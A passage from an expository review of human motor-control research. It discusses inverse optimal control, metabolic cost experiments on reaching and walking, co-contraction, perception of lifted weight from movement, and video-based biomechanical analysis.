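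Two similar studies of walking paths found very different weights. Maroger, Stasse and Watier (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control to Model Human Trajectories During Locomotion*, asked ten people to walk to a table from ten positions, facing four different ways at the start. This gave 400 walks of 0.6 to 5.5 metres. Their cost penalised time, acceleration in three directions (forwards, sideways and turning) and facing away from the goal. They borrowed this form from Mombaur and colleagues, who had fitted it to other walkers in 2010. The weights in the table are relative to the weight on forward acceleration.

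| Cost | 2010 weights | 2021 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Forward acceleration | 1 | 1 |
| Sideways acceleration | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| Turning acceleration | 1.4 | Almost 0 |
| Facing away from the goal | 4.3 | 2.5 |

Taken literally, the 2010 weights mean that walkers found it easier to accelerate sideways than forwards, while the 2021 weights mean that they found it five times as hard to accelerate sideways as forwards. Maroger and colleagues say the reason for the difference is unclear, but suggest that it may be the method of computing the best path or the longer distances. They suspect that the turning cost is redundant, because the other terms already depend on which way the body faces. If so, its near-zero weight doesn't mean that turning is effortless.

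The 2021 weights nevertheless reproduce the average walk well. The computed path was typically 7.7 cm and 22 degrees from the average human path, while individual walkers' paths were typically 10.7 cm and 28 degrees from it. The researchers judged that the model described the average walker but only six of the ten individuals. They fitted and evaluated the weights on the same walks. The model also contains no masses or forces, so it would assign the same cost to a walker with or without a heavy rucksack if the path and speed were the same.

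One way to reduce the ambiguity is to fit fewer unknowns. In one version of its analysis, *Walking speeds are lower for short distance and turning locomotion*, a study of people with leg prostheses, keeps the energy cost of steady walking fixed and fits only the costs of turning and of changing speed. The researchers chose the values for which the energy-saving speeds came closest to the speeds people preferred. They did not measure the energy these walkers used to turn or speed up, so the two estimates depend on the assumption that the walkers were saving energy and can't be used as evidence for it.

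Changing the situation can help show whether fitted weights mean anything. In *Learning Personalised Human Sit-to-Stand Motion Strategies via Inverse Musculoskeletal Optimal Control*, Gordon, Christou and colleagues asked four people to stand up from a bench on a treadmill. In some trials the treadmill had a 50% chance of jerking under their feet. The researchers compared ordinary trials with trials in which a slip could have happened but didn't, using five of each per person. Their cost had six terms: effort (the cube of the control at each joint), stability, and the loads on the back, hip, knee and ankle.

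All four people moved differently when a slip was possible. The researchers report weights for three of them, scaled so that the six weights add up to 1. The weight on stability rose from 0.05 to 0.37 in one person and from 0 to 0.21 in another, but stayed at 0 in the third. The weight on effort rose from 0.17 to 0.29 in the third person, who seemed indifferent to stability, and fell slightly in the other two.

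Gordon and colleagues first tested their method on eight simulated movements with known weights. They treated each set of six weights as a point in space, and the distance between the true and recovered points averaged 0.12, with a maximum of 0.37. The weights recovered for the three people differed between the two conditions by 0.26, 0.50 and 0.39. The smallest of these differences could easily be an error of the method, especially as real recordings matched the model less well than simulated ones. For one person, no weights reproduced the movement of the lower back, so the list of costs was probably incomplete.

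The model also has a single motor at each joint, so it can't represent co-contraction, a likely response to the threat of a slip. If people co-contracted, the fit could account for the change in their movement only by altering the weights on stability, load or net effort.

### Dividing force among muscles after a stroke

Electrodes on the skin record the electrical activity of muscles, which can supply some of the information that motion lacks. In *Inverse Optimal Control of Muscle Force Sharing During Pathological Gait*, Bečanović, Bonnet and colleagues (2025) used such recordings from two men with weakness on the right side after a stroke, who walked on a treadmill at about 0.5 metres a second. For ten strides of each leg, a model converted the electrical activity into forces for about 35 muscles. Earlier researchers had calibrated the model so that those forces produced the joint torques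 calculated from motion capture.

The joint torques were therefore known, and the researchers looked for a cost that would divide them among the muscles as the electrical recordings indicated. They tried 15 costs based on muscle force, stress, activation, power or energy, and fitted a separate mixture for each leg. On the unaffected side, the largest weight went to peak muscle activation in one man (0.94) and to average squared activation in the other (0.47). On the affected side, muscle power, which is a muscle's force times the speed at which it changes length, had the largest weight in both men (0.56 and 0.90). The cost representing metabolic energy never had a weight above 0.04.

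The fitted costs for the unaffected legs transferred fairly well between the two men. The typical error in muscle force rose from 178 to 184 newtons in one man and from 205 to 216 in the other. The costs for the affected legs transferred much less well, with errors rising from 213 to 283 newtons and from 165 to 257. In the first case, the borrowed mixture did worse than 13 of the 15 candidate costs on their own.

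Bečanović and colleagues suggest that muscle power fits the affected legs because stroke often causes spasticity, in which muscles resist being stretched quickly. Power was the only one of the 15 costs that included muscle speed. It might also fit if the affected legs co-contract a great deal, meaning that opposing muscles tense against each other. Muscle power, like absolute work, is zero when nothing moves, so co-contraction around a nearly still joint adds almost nothing to this cost, even though it uses energy. With two men and no healthy comparison group, the data can't distinguish these explanations.

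The muscle forces are also estimates, since nobody can measure them directly in a walking person. But estimating them doesn't require assuming an effort cost, as the usual way of dividing torque among muscles does, so the inference avoids the circularity described earlier. Motion alone could not have shown how the muscles divided the torques, because all 15 costs must produce the same total torques.

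### What a good fit establishes

If a list of costs closely matches the movements it was fitted to, it is flexible enough to describe them. Predicting movements left out of the fit is stronger evidence for the costs, because fitting chance features of the first movements won't help predict new ones. How much stronger depends on how the new movements differ from the fitted ones. The 2025 reaching study predicted further reaches from the same postures to the same bar. The person's average recorded reach might have predicted these as well without any cost function, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

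Predicting movement in a new situation is harder than reproducing recorded movement. *Benchmarking the predictive capability of human gait simulations* simulates walking in several conditions, using a cost that includes metabolic power, muscle activation and joint acceleration. The weights come from an earlier publication and aren't adjusted for each condition, so errors in the simulations stay visible.

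A cost that predicts movement perfectly may still not be the one the person minimises. In the single-joint example, the cost that weights squared acceleration by 1/(s(1 − s)) predicts exactly the same reach as torque change for every distance and duration. An observer could fit it to short reaches, test it on long ones and find no error. But if the person also dislikes taking time, the two costs predict different durations for a heavier load, as jerk and force change do. Neither analysis of the bar-reaching experiment could have detected this difference, because both took the duration of each reach from the recording.

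## Laboratory experiments that measure or change the cost of moving

In a laboratory, researchers can measure some things that a film of movement does not record, such as how much oxygen a person consumes and the electrical activity of their muscles. They can also change the cost of a movement, for example with a motorised brace, and see whether people start to move differently. Both kinds of experiment help to show whether a cost fitted to recorded movement corresponds to anything in the body.

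### The energy used to swing the arms

Breathing takes minutes to reflect a change in energy use, so it can't show how much energy a single reach uses. In *The energetic basis for smooth human arm movements*, Wong, Cluff and colleagues (2021) therefore asked ten people to swing both arms from side to side in time with a metronome. Each person did this for six minutes at each of five rhythms, while a robotic frame supported the weight of their arms.

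For a swing of amplitude A repeated f times a second, peak speed is proportional to A·f, peak torque to A·f² and peak jerk to A·f³. Mechanical power is torque times speed, so its average is proportional to A²·f³. The researchers kept power constant by reducing the amplitude as the frequency rose, from 12.5 degrees at 0.58 cycles a second to 3.5 degrees at 1.36. The last row of the table is their measurement, and the other rows are calculated from these amplitudes and frequencies.

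| Quantity | Fastest rhythm relative to slowest |
|---|---|
| Peak hand speed | 0.66 |
| Average mechanical power | 1.0 |
| Peak torque | 1.5 |
| Peak jerk | 3.6 |
| Average squared jerk | 13 |
| Energy used per second, above sitting still | 3.6 |

Energy use rose from 5.3 to 19.0 watts, although the hands moved more slowly and did no more mechanical work per second. An observer would rank the rhythms in the wrong order if they judged effort by speed, rate them all the same if they judged it by mechanical power, and rank them correctly if they judged it by jerk. Peak jerk closely matches energy use only by coincidence, because some of the energy goes into mechanical work, which stayed the same. Squared jerk, the usual proxy, overstates the rise by a factor of more than three.

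Wong and colleagues attribute the rise to a *force-rate cost*, the energy needed to change muscle force quickly. Calcium released into a muscle's fibres activates it, and pumps use energy to return the calcium to storage so that the muscle relaxes. Force builds up more slowly than activation, so a brief pulse of force requires a stronger burst of activation, and more calcium, than a long pulse of the same size. If the energy used for this in each cycle is proportional to the peak rate of change of torque, which scales with A·f³, then the energy used per second scales with A·f⁴ and rises about 8.5-fold across the experiment. The data fit a constant 3.9 watts plus a part that rises from 1.7 to 14.5 watts. The constant is close to the 5 watts that the researchers expected the mechanical work to require.

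Recordings of muscle activity support this explanation. Activity rose faster than torque as the rhythm quickened, as expected if short pulses need stronger bursts. But the activity of opposing muscles also overlapped more at the faster rhythms, so co-contraction may have used some of the extra energy. The researchers measured energy use for the whole body and acknowledge that they can't rule out other processes. They also tested the force-rate cost on a second set of ten people who made different swings. The coefficient from the first experiment, unadjusted, accounted for 42% of the variation in energy use.

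A standard computer model of muscle energy predicted that energy use would rise from 33 to 47 watts. These values were up to six times too high, and the predicted increase was much too small. An analyst who used the model to estimate energy use from arm movements would therefore get both the amount and the trend wrong.

The inertia of the arms and frame was fixed, so torque change was proportional to jerk, and the experiment can't show whether energy use depends on torque change or on jerk. If the proposed mechanism is right, strapping a weight to each arm would raise energy use even if jerk stayed the same.

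Wong and colleagues then computed the hand movement that would minimise the measured cost over 30 cm in 0.65 seconds. Its speed curve was smooth and bell-shaped, and had a correlation of 0.99 with human data. Minimising squared torque change instead gave a correlation of 0.98. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish their theory from the noise-based minimum-variance account, because both predict similar reaches. They suggest that accuracy may dominate in fast, precise movements and energy in slower ones.

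### Force without movement

The researchers who measured the energy cost of holding a squat have since studied forces that change while the body stays still. Sekaripuram Muralidhar, Heitman and colleagues (2025), in *Metabolic energy expenditure for time-varying isometric forces*, asked 11 people to sit and press one foot against a fixed plate, following a wave of force on a screen. In 297 trials of five minutes each, they varied the average force, the size of the wave, and how quickly the force rose and fell. The best fit was

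energy per second = a₀ + a₁ · F^1.36 + a₂ · (rate of rise)^2.55 + a₃ · (rate of fall)^2.55

where F is the average force and a₀ differs from person to person. The formula accounted for 79% of the variation in energy use. Leaving out the two rate terms made predictions of new trials only about 5% worse, so the level of force mattered more than its rate of change in this task.

Lowering the force took about three times as much energy as raising it at the same rate. One possible reason is that the muscle has to pump calcium back into storage to relax. Another is that people brought the force down quickly by tensing the opposing muscles. The force under the foot would be the same either way, so distinguishing these explanations would require recordings from the muscles.

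The two laboratories agree that changing force uses energy but disagree on how fast that use grows with the size of the change. If the changes in force double in size at the same rhythm, the force-rate cost doubles under the law that Wong and colleagues propose and rises nearly sixfold under the newer law. Even an observer who knew every torque exactly would get different energy estimates from the two laws.

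Sekaripuram Muralidhar and colleagues also report that another muscle model predicted only about 7% of the energy people used in a similar task. Such models can therefore greatly underestimate the energy used without movement, as well as overestimate the energy used to swing the arms.

### What silent muscles reveal

Electrodes on the skin show when a muscle is active, and its periods of inactivity can help identify the cost a person minimises. In *The Inactivation Principle*, Berret, Darlot and colleagues (2008) proved that someone who minimises a cost resembling absolute work will briefly switch off both opposing muscles at a joint in the middle of a fast movement. Conversely, they proved that if an optimal movement contains such a period of inactivity, the slope of the cost must jump at zero force.

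The single mass from earlier shows why. Suppose it moves forwards at speed v, and the mover pays |F·v| for absolute work plus α·F² for large forces. Let p be the value of one more newton of forward force at this moment, which depends on what remains of the movement. Early on, p is positive because the mass needs speed. Later it is negative because the mass has to stop. At each moment the best force minimises

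|F·v| + α·F² − p·F

The first bit of forward force adds v per newton to the cost and p per newton to the benefit, so pushing helps only if p is greater than v. Braking helps only if p is less than −v, and between these limits the best force is exactly zero. Since p changes continuously from positive to negative, it takes some time to go from v to −v, and the muscles are silent during that time. If the cost were only α·F², the best force would be p/(2α), which passes through zero for just an instant.

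The same reasoning explains the converse. With a smooth cost, the force could stay at zero only if p stayed at one exact value, which happens only by coincidence. But the converse doesn't identify which quantity the mover's cost depends on, because a cost proportional to the size of the force, regardless of speed, also has a kink at zero and produces a silence. The argument also assumes that the person is minimising some total cost.

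Berret and colleagues recorded people making fast arm movements up and down, most lasting around 0.4 seconds. In upward movements with a straight arm, the shoulder and elbow muscles were all inactive at the same time for about 30 milliseconds. This was clear in 85% of trials. The inactivity was less clear in downward movements. The triceps sometimes stayed slightly active, probably to keep the elbow straight.

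The strength of this evidence depends on how reliably electrodes distinguish silence from weak activity. Ignoring gravity, the torque in a minimum-jerk movement lasting 0.36 seconds stays below about a fifth of its peak for the middle 30 milliseconds. If the electrodes missed activity that weak, a person with a perfectly smooth cost would appear to have a silent period of the same length. Berret and colleagues stress that all the muscles stopped at the same instant, which they take as a sign of a deliberate strategy.

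They also found that the silence came slightly after peak speed in upward movements and slightly before it in downward ones, as their model predicts. But this order follows from mechanics alone. At peak speed the arm isn't accelerating, so the muscles must still be holding it up against gravity. On the way up, they can reach zero torque only after that, once the arm is slowing. The timing therefore doesn't help distinguish a cost with a kink from a smooth one.

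A camera could in principle detect part of this pattern, because an arm with no muscle torque moves as if in free fall. But 30 milliseconds is only three frames at 100 frames a second, and the acceleration would have to be estimated from noisy position measurements. Even a perfect recording of the movement could not distinguish two inactive muscles from two that pull equally hard against each other.

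### When tensing both muscles saves effort

*Antagonistic co-contraction can minimize muscular effort in systems with uncertainty* (Koelewijn and Van Den Bogert, 2022) shows in simulation that co-contraction can reduce total effort when the body faces unpredictable disturbances. People who co-contract may therefore still be saving effort, even though co-contraction uses energy without producing movement.

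The researchers simulated a 1 kg weight on top of a half-metre rod, with a muscle on either side of the hinge at its base. Random pushes changed every tenth of a second, and the muscles had to keep the rod within an average of about 5 degrees of upright for 20 seconds. Both muscles received the same constant command, and each also received a correction based on how far the rod had tilted and how fast it was moving. The researchers searched for the settings that minimized the average squared command. They then repeated the search with the constant command held at almost zero, so that the muscles could only react.

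When corrections were immediate, adding co-contraction reduced effort by at most 0.4% in the tasks that both controllers could perform. When each correction arrived 10 milliseconds late, adding co-contraction reduced effort by 20%, from 0.120 to 0.096. With delays of 15 milliseconds or more, the controller that could only react failed to keep the rod steady enough.

Tense muscles resist a push before any correction can arrive, so later corrections can be smaller. This makes tensing worthwhile in the simulation because it squares the muscle commands to calculate effort. A muscle that alternates between commands of 0 and 0.4 for equal times has an average squared command of 0.08. A muscle held at 0.25 has an average squared command of only 0.0625, although its average command is higher. If effort were proportional to the command, the steady muscle would require more effort. The simulation therefore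 doesn't show that co-contraction saves metabolic energy, which the researchers didn't calculate.

Co-contraction, or tensing opposing muscles at the same time, does not prove that a person is indifferent to effort. Someone standing stiffly on a bus may have found the least effortful way to cope with sudden braking, but an observer who films them might conclude that they waste energy or value stiffness for its own sake. To infer how heavily the person weighs effort, the observer would have to know what disturbances the person expects, including ones that never happen.

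People may not find the lowest-cost level of co-contraction. Ganesh (2010) concluded from experiments on muscle co-activation that people settle on a compromise between reducing error, reducing effort and repeating what they remember, rather than searching for the best overall solution. If so, the level of co-contraction partly reflects a person's history, and a cost inferred from it would too.

### Changing the cheapest way to walk

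At a given speed, people usually walk with the step rate that uses the least energy. They may be trying to save energy, or the habit may have developed over a lifetime for other reasons. Selinger, O'Connor and colleagues (2015), in *Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost during Walking*, tested these explanations by changing which step rate used the least energy.

People walked on a treadmill at 1.25 metres a second while wearing motorised knee braces that resisted bending. In one condition the resistance grew with quicker steps, so the step rate that used the least energy was lower than usual. In the other it grew with slower steps, so that rate was higher than usual. For the first 12 minutes, people kept to their usual step rate in both conditions. The researchers then had them try a wide range of step rates for 15 minutes, partly by following a metronome.

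After this practice, people chose step rates that were 5.7% lower in the first condition and 6.9% higher in the second. Measurements of their breathing showed that these rates were at or near the new energy minimum. People used 8.1% and 4.0% less energy, respectively, than at their old step rates. When the metronome held them at some other rate and then stopped, they returned to the new one within seconds. This was too fast for them to have sensed their energy use and searched again, so they had probably learned to predict which rate used the least energy.

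Selinger and colleagues designed the braces so that the step rate with the least resistance at the knees differed from the one with the lowest energy use, and people settled closer to the one with the lowest energy use. When people followed the metronome at a step rate with low resistance and were then free to choose their own, they moved back to one with higher resistance. This suggests that they were not simply trying to reduce the resistance. Other explanations remain possible, but they would have to predict changes of about the same size in both directions. Later experiments by the same laboratory and others have found that people also adjust other aspects of walking in ways that save energy.

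An observer who filmed only the first 12 minutes, and knew how the braces worked, would wrongly conclude that the walkers didn't care about an energy saving of several per cent, because the same walkers took the saving once they had experienced it. After the braces stopped resisting, people kept the new step rate for minutes although it no longer used the least energy. Inverse optimal control assumes that the recorded movement is optimal for the current situation, but these walkers often moved in a way that suited a previous one.

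### Reaches that don't take the cheapest path

Kistemaker, Wong and Gribble (2010), in *The central nervous system does not minimize energy cost in arm movements*, ran a similar test on the arm and got the opposite result. People moved a robot's handle between two points while the robot pushed on their hand. The researchers designed the forces so that the path needing the least energy was very different from people's usual one. After long practice, people still moved just as they did without the forces, and so used much more energy than necessary. Even after the researchers made them practise the lowest-energy path, they returned to their usual one when they were free to choose.

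People seem to care about how the path of their hand looks and feels. In 1995 Daniel Wolpert and colleagues secretly distorted what people saw, so that a straight hand movement appeared curved on the display. The distortion vanished at the target, so people could have reached it by moving exactly as before. Instead they curved their real hand path in the opposite direction, which made the visible path straighter.

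Kistemaker, Wong and Gribble (2014) combined the two methods in *The cost of moving optimally*. They assigned 49 men to seven groups, each with a different combination of robot force and visual distortion. The forces made curving the hand to the right easier on the muscles, without changing the jerk of any given path. The distortion shifted the displayed hand by up to 3 cm halfway through a 30 cm reach, which changed the jerk people saw but not the work their muscles had to do. In a pilot study, nobody noticed a 3 cm shift, but at 5 cm some people realised something was wrong and the participants stopped relying on the display.

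Kistemaker and colleagues used a detailed model of the arm to compute the best path under each candidate cost, including squared muscle activation, torque change, muscle fatigue and jerk. None of the costs based on muscles or forces predicted the paths that people took. A cost that combined the jerk people saw with the jerk they felt predicted the paths in all seven groups. The researchers conclude that people first plan a path and then work out how to activate their muscles to follow it.

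If they are right, effort doesn't influence the shape of a reach, so the shape reveals little about how much weight people give to effort. But other experiments suggest that forces can alter planned paths. In the spring experiment by Uno and colleagues, people settled on a curved path after practice. Cashaback, McGregor and Gribble (2015) report in *The human motor system alters its reaching movement plan* that people also change how they reach in response to forces that depend on the hand's position, even when those forces don't prevent them from succeeding.

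### Lifting with and against gravity

Experimenters can use gravity to test for an effort cost without changing the path of the hand. When a straight arm rotates at the shoulder, the hand has to follow an arc, so a person can choose only how its speed varies along the way. They can save muscular work by accelerating early on the way up, because gravity helps to stop the arm, and by letting gravity provide some of the acceleration on the way down. In the 2008 recordings, straight-armed movements reached peak speed after 42% of their duration on the way up and 54% on the way down.

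Gaveau, Berret and colleagues (2016), in *Direction-dependent arm kinematics reveal optimal integration of gravity cues*, asked 15 people to make this kind of movement in 17 directions, from straight up through sideways to straight down. The fraction of the time spent accelerating changed steadily with the work done by gravity, with an average correlation of 0.84 within individuals. A cost that combined absolute work and jerk predicted this pattern. Minimum jerk, minimum variance and minimum torque change each predicted a fraction that did not vary with direction.

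The difference between upward and downward movements might instead come from the muscles, which behave differently when they shorten and when they lengthen, or from the nerves that control them. To test this, the researchers took 11 people on an aircraft that flew in arcs to create short periods of weightlessness. Without gravity, the difference should have disappeared at once if it came from the muscles and persisted if it came from the nerves. It persisted during the first two periods of weightlessness but was no longer detectable from the third onwards, after about 30 practice movements. This suggests that people were planning their movements to take advantage of gravity and gradually updated the plan when gravity was gone.

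The aircraft experiment makes a muscular explanation unlikely, but it doesn't show that people were saving metabolic energy, because the researchers didn't measure it. They also found that the predicted difference between directions shrinks as the weight on jerk increases. An observer with only a recording of the movement and an assumed model of the arm could therefore use the size of the difference to help estimate how much a person cares about work relative to smoothness. The effect is small, though. In a movement lasting 0.36 seconds, the difference between 42% and 54% is about four frames at 100 frames a second.

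### Why walking and reaching seem to disagree

Walkers adapted to save 4% of their energy, while people in the robot's force field apparently ignored a much larger saving. One possible reason is that reaching uses so little energy that savings hardly matter. Walking with the braces took around 4.5 watts per kilogram, so a 70 kg person saved roughly 13 to 25 watts by changing their step rate, which is comparable to the total power used to swing both arms at the fastest rhythm Wong and colleagues tested. A single swing of one arm took about 3.5 joules. But the robot pushed hard enough to make reaching take considerably more energy than this, so the small amount of energy used in reaching is probably not the whole explanation.

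Lack of experience can't explain the result either. The walkers changed their step rate after trying other rates, but people in the 2010 experiment practised the path that took the least energy and still abandoned it.

A more serious problem is that the lowest-energy path in that experiment came from a muscle model. Wong and colleagues note that nobody had tested that model's energy predictions against measurements, and the model they did test was wrong by up to a factor of six. People may therefore have had less energy to save than the researchers thought. This objection is weaker against the 2014 experiment, which also ruled out squared activation and torque change. But those predictions also came from a model of the arm, and measuring oxygen consumption on both paths would be a better test.

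The experiments also measure different choices. The walkers changed the timing of their steps, and the people lifting their arms changed the timing of their acceleration. The force-field experiments measured the path of the hand, and at least the 2014 version required each reach to fit a narrow time window. Perhaps effort influences when people move and where they finish more than the path they take between two fixed points. The experiment by Vu and colleagues fits this idea, since loading the forearm changed where people finished but had no detectable effect on curvature. The spring experiment doesn't fit it, because the path changed.

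Wong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people used less energy as they learned to reach against unfamiliar forces. But Selinger and colleagues point out that energy use can fall because people are becoming more accurate or more stable. To show that people are trying to save energy, an experiment has to make the movement that uses the least energy differ from the one that is most accurate or most stable.

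### Energy and the value of time

As with jerk, minimising energy alone would make reaches very slow, so many recent theories add a cost for each second that passes. In 2025, Wong, Herspiegel and Kuo, in *Energy and time trade-offs explain everyday human reaching movements*, proposed that people reaching for things like cups and pens minimise

E + c · T

where E is the metabolic energy of the reach, T is its duration and c is what the person would pay, in joules, to save a second. At the best duration, the energy needed to go slightly faster exactly equals the value of the time saved. If shortening a particular reach by 0.1 seconds would take 2 more joules, for example, the person must value time at about 20 joules a second. The analyst can therefore calculate c from the duration of one reach, if they know how energy depends on duration.

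According to Wong and colleagues, the value of c inferred from a single reach predicts how the same person will reach over any other distance. Asking people to move faster or slower changes c, and the new value predicts their other reaches under the same instruction. They report that the theory predicts speeds and durations more accurately than earlier models. Predicting reaches over a new distance is a stronger test than fitting more reaches of the same kind, because averaging the earlier reaches wouldn't predict the new ones.

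How duration grows with distance is another check on the energy cost. For speed curves of the same shape, mechanical work is proportional to D²/T² and the force-rate cost to D/T³. Doubling the distance would make the best duration 59% longer if work were the only energy cost, and 19% longer if the force-rate cost were the only one. A person whose durations grew by more than 59% or less than 19% must care about something else, whatever the value of c.

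How fast someone reaches seems to be a fairly stable personal characteristic, based on repeated measurements of the same people by Berret, Castanier and colleagues (2018) in *Vigour of self-paced reaching movement*. The researchers inferred a cost of time for each person and looked for links with impulsiveness and a tendency to become bored. Their approach calculates the cost of effort from a model of the body and attributes all the differences between people to the value of time, so someone who finds movement unusually tiring would appear unusually patient.

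Most of these studies infer the value of time without changing the cost of energy. A published review of *Optimization of energy and time predicts dynamic speeds for human walking* objects that a claim about the trade-off requires experiments that vary the two costs independently. Verdel, Bruneau and colleagues (2023), in *The value of time in the invigoration of human movements*, come closer to such a test for arm movements, using a robotic brace to change how much energy it took to reach quickly. All the participants spent substantial energy to save time on the way up. On the way down they also saved time, but by staying almost inactive and letting gravity do the work. People who balance time against energy should behave this way, and the result would be hard to explain if they simply had a favourite speed.

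The value of c may also include motives other than saving time. *Perceived effort for motor control and decision-making* notes that people move faster towards larger rewards, which energy alone can't explain. An observer who didn't know how much someone wanted a cup of coffee would mistake their eagerness for a high value of time. People also slow down to avoid missing, which also complicates estimates of c. *Disentangling the effects of metabolic cost and accuracy on movement speed* describes the role of metabolic cost in reaching speed as still undetermined.

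Measured energy costs would give an observer a scale in joules, which the earlier proofs showed motion can't supply. But the scale holds only for the body and load measured in the laboratory. In the energy formula that Wong and colleagues used, doubling the inertia that the muscles move doubles both the work and the force-rate cost of the same movement. An observer who films a reach and assumes half the true inertia of the arm and its load will therefore infer half the true value of c.

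## What people and computer vision can tell about effort by watching

People can often guess a parcel's weight by watching someone carry it. The earlier proofs showed that one film can fit many different efforts, but they allowed for every movement that mechanics permits. Real people may move in a narrower range of ways, so a film of them could reveal more about effort to a human observer or a computer than the proofs imply.

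### Judging weight from points of light

Runeson and Frykholm (1981), in *Visual perception of lifted weight*, filmed people lifting and carrying a box so that only 21 bright patches on the body and box were visible. For each extra kilogram in the box, the 26 observers' estimates rose by 0.87 kg on average, with a spread of 3.8 kg. With live lifts, estimates rose by 1.00 kg per extra kilogram, with a spread of 3.1 kg. People who judged similar boxes by feel had a smaller spread, 2.0 kg, but their estimates rose by 1.20 kg per extra kilogram, exaggerating the differences between boxes.

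The two researchers argued that a movement specifies the forces behind it, which they called the *kinematic specification of dynamics*. The earlier example of two identical lifts with different boxes doesn't contradict this, because the claim is about how people actually move. Suppose a 70 kg person holds a 20 kg box 40 cm in front of the middle of their feet. To keep the combined centre of mass over the same spot, they have to shift their body back by about 11 cm. A 1 kg box requires a shift of only 0.6 cm. Feet are long enough that a lifter could lean less and still balance, but most people probably lean at least part of the way.

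In 1983 the same researchers had lifters try to mislead observers about the weight of a box. *Kinematic Form and Scaling* (Bingham, 1987) reports that observers could tell with fair accuracy both how heavy the box was and how heavy the lifter wanted it to seem. Balance may explain why, since a lifter who copied the 11 cm lean with a nearly empty box would be close to toppling backwards. But anyone can lift slowly, and Bingham notes that slow fake lifts did make boxes look heavier. *Are We Real When We Fake?* reports that the way a hand approaches an object also gives information about the object's weight, but less so when the person is only miming the grasp.

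Part of the argument for this claim, as Bingham describes it, is that people move in ways that save energy and make control easier. That is a weakness for anyone studying effort, because an analyst who wants to find out whether a mover is saving energy can't start by assuming it.

### The cues observers use

*The limits of visual mass perception* (Shim, Hecht and colleagues, 2009) first tested observers under nearly ideal conditions. Eighteen people lifted a 15.9 kg box themselves, then watched point-light films of one man lifting boxes of 2.3 to 29.5 kg and judged the weight of each box. Their average error was 4.0 kg. Always answering 15.9 kg would have given an average error of 8.2 kg, so watching the lifts roughly halved the error.

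When the researchers edited out the lifter and left only the box visible, the correlation between real and estimated weight dropped from 0.9 to 0.52. When they changed the playback speed by 10 or 20%, boxes looked lighter in faster films, and most observers didn't notice anything wrong. This supports the psychologists Gilden and Proffitt's argument that people judge forces by rules of thumb, such as "fast means light". In Shim and Carlton (1997), *Perception of kinematic characteristics in the motion of lifted weight*, lifters changed their speed, hip angle and pause before lifting as the weight changed. When the researchers manipulated all three cues, speed influenced observers the most. But observers also used other cues, because changing the speed had less effect when they could see the lifter as well as the box.

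Observers also overlook useful information. Hamilton, Joyce and colleagues (2005), in *Kinematic cues in perceptual weight judgement and their origins in box lifting*, asked ten people to lift small boxes of 50 to 850 grams without knowing the weight. The time a person spent gripping the box before it moved accounted for 34% of the variation in weight, and the duration of the lift for 19%. The researchers then made videos in which they stretched or shortened each phase separately. In one experiment they changed the durations of the grip and the first eighth of a second of the lift by the same proportions. Grip duration accounted for only 2% of the variation in observers' judgements, and the duration of the start of the lift for 15%. Observers may ignore the grip because the fingers hardly move, but a computer could time it easily.

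That cue may disappear with practice. Hamilton and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who repeatedly lifted a box of known weight settled into a standard movement regardless of its weight. A skilled demonstrator's movements may therefore reveal less about the load than a beginner's.

The rule "fast means light" can also mislead observers about the load, because a slow lifter may simply be weak or in no hurry.

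Observers seem to be better at judging how hard someone is working than how much they are lifting. Shim and colleagues filmed a 58 kg gymnast and a much stronger 141 kg man lifting boxes. Observers judged a 75 kg box lifted by the strong man to be about as heavy as a 29.5 kg box lifted by the gymnast. Each box was about half its lifter's body weight. Observers even guessed that the gymnast was the heavier man. Bingham found that people without a reference lift were relatively better at judging effort as a percentage of the lifter's maximum than at judging weight in pounds.

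In *Understanding the Impact of Visual and Kinematic Information*, Yamac, O'Sullivan and Neff (2024) showed observers recorded dumbbell lifts on virtual characters and varied the size of the dumbbell. The motion largely determined how much effort observers saw, while the dumbbell's size strongly affected how heavy they thought it was. In *Sensorimotor expertise influences perceptual weight judgments during observation of a sport-specific gesture*, powerlifters were better than non-experts at judging the weight of a barbell at 80% or 90% of the lifter's maximum, but not at 100%, probably because the lifter's trembling made the effort obvious to everyone.

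### What infants infer from a barrier

Observers can sometimes learn what an agent wants without estimating any forces. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (2017), Liu, Ullman and colleagues showed 80 infants animations of a round character that approached two others, a square and a triangle. It would jump a low barrier but not a medium one to reach the square, and a medium barrier but not a high one to reach the triangle. Then the barriers disappeared and the character chose between the square and the triangle.

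The infants looked longer when the character chose the square, which the researchers interpret as surprise. Two further experiments replaced the barriers with ramps and with gaps in the floor, so that no single feature, such as height or path length, could explain all the results. Across the three experiments, infants looked for 27.0 seconds on average when the character chose the square and 21.6 seconds when it chose the triangle.

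Liu and colleagues explain this with a model in which an agent maximises reward minus cost, R − C. The character's choices then imply

R(triangle) > C(medium barrier) > R(square)

The observer can't see the effort of jumping a barrier, so they use the barrier itself as a proxy. This requires the medium barrier to take this character the same effort on both occasions, but the observer doesn't need to know how much. The observer can therefore infer the order of the rewards but not their sizes. If we added 10 to both rewards and to the effort of jumping every barrier, the character would make the same choices.

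Comparing two agents requires a stronger assumption. If an adult steps over a knee-high wall to fetch a ball and a toddler refuses, we can't conclude that the adult wants the ball more, because crossing the wall takes the toddler far more effort. An observer would need to know how that effort depends on the agent's size and strength.

The experiments also don't show what kind of cost the infants considered. Liu and colleagues say it could be physical work, the feeling of effort, or both. Danger is another possibility in the experiment with gaps, because the infants had first watched a ball roll into each gap and shatter.

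### From video to forces

Computer systems usually try to calculate effort in stages. They find the body's pose in each frame, convert it into joint angles, calculate joint torques by inverse dynamics, divide the torques among the muscles, and estimate the energy those muscles use. Errors at each stage carry over into the next.

OpenCap, a free system published in 2023, was an important step because it needs no equipment beyond two or more phones. *Video-based biomechanical analysis captures disease-specific movement signatures of different neuromuscular diseases* describes how one neural network locates points on the body in each video and another turns them into a fuller set of anatomical markers. OpenSim then fits a jointed skeleton to the markers. OpenCap can also estimate forces by simulating the muscles and skeleton. *Pose-to-Biomechanics* (2026) describes a successor that works with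 a single phone.

Most tests of such systems check only joint angles. *Can OpenCap deliver valid and reliable kinematic data for motion analysis?* pooled 11 studies and found a typical error of 5.9 degrees. *Video-Based Markerless Motion Capture for Clinical and Rehabilitation Biomechanics* (Delaplace, Piche and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 117 studies of video systems and found typical errors of 5 to 6 degrees for the leg joints, seen from the side. Only nine of the 117 checked forces or joint torques against force plates.

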